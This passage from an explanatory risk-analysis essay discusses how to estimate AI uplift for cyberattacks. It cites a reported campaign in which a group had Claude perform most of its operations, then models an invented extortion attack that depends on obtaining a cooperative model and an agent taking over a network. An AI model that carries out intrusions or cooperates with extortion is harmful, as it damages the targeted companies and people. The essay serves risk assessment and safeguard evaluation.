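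If the figure does refer to hours, the same people could run five times as many operations in the same time with AI doing 80 per cent of the work, and ten times as many with AI doing 90 per cent. This increase would be volume uplift. The campaign does not show how much efficacy uplift there was, because nobody knows how many of the same targets the group would have entered without AI.

The account also comes from a single company, which could observe the group's use of Claude but not necessarily the rest of its work. It is good evidence that a capable group delegated much of a real campaign to AI, but weaker evidence for any particular percentage. A chain that used 80 or 90 per cent as an input would be more precise than its source.

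### When one system carries out the whole attack

Step-by-step uplift models assume that a person performs each step a little better with AI's help. When an agent performs all the steps, its operator's technical skill matters much less. The evaluator can also directly measure the agent's chance of finishing, so there is little reason to multiply 32 estimates. A single leaf then replaces the many and represents the agent completing that part of the attack within a given budget.

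The range result still isn't an estimate of uplift, because it has no baseline. Suppose an agent finishes an attack 90 per cent of the time for anyone who runs it. An expert who would have succeeded 70 per cent of the time alone gains 20 percentage points, while a novice who would have succeeded once in a thousand attempts gains almost 90. The institute did not measure how much the models it tested could help a human attacker. Its estimate that The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours doesn't show anyone's chance of success.

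A short chain remains useful for modelling what happens before and after the agent's part. In an invented extortion attack, a criminal has a 50 per cent chance of getting a model that will cooperate, a 60 per cent chance of getting into a company's network, and a 30 per cent chance of collecting a ransom once an agent has taken the network over. The whole attack succeeds 0.9 per cent of the time if the agent takes over the network 10 per cent of the time, and 8.1 per cent if it does so 90 per cent of the time. A perfect agent would raise this only to 9 per cent, so further progress on the range would add little risk unless AI also improved the other steps. Safeguards that halved the chance of getting a cooperative model would halve the risk, however skilled the agent was.
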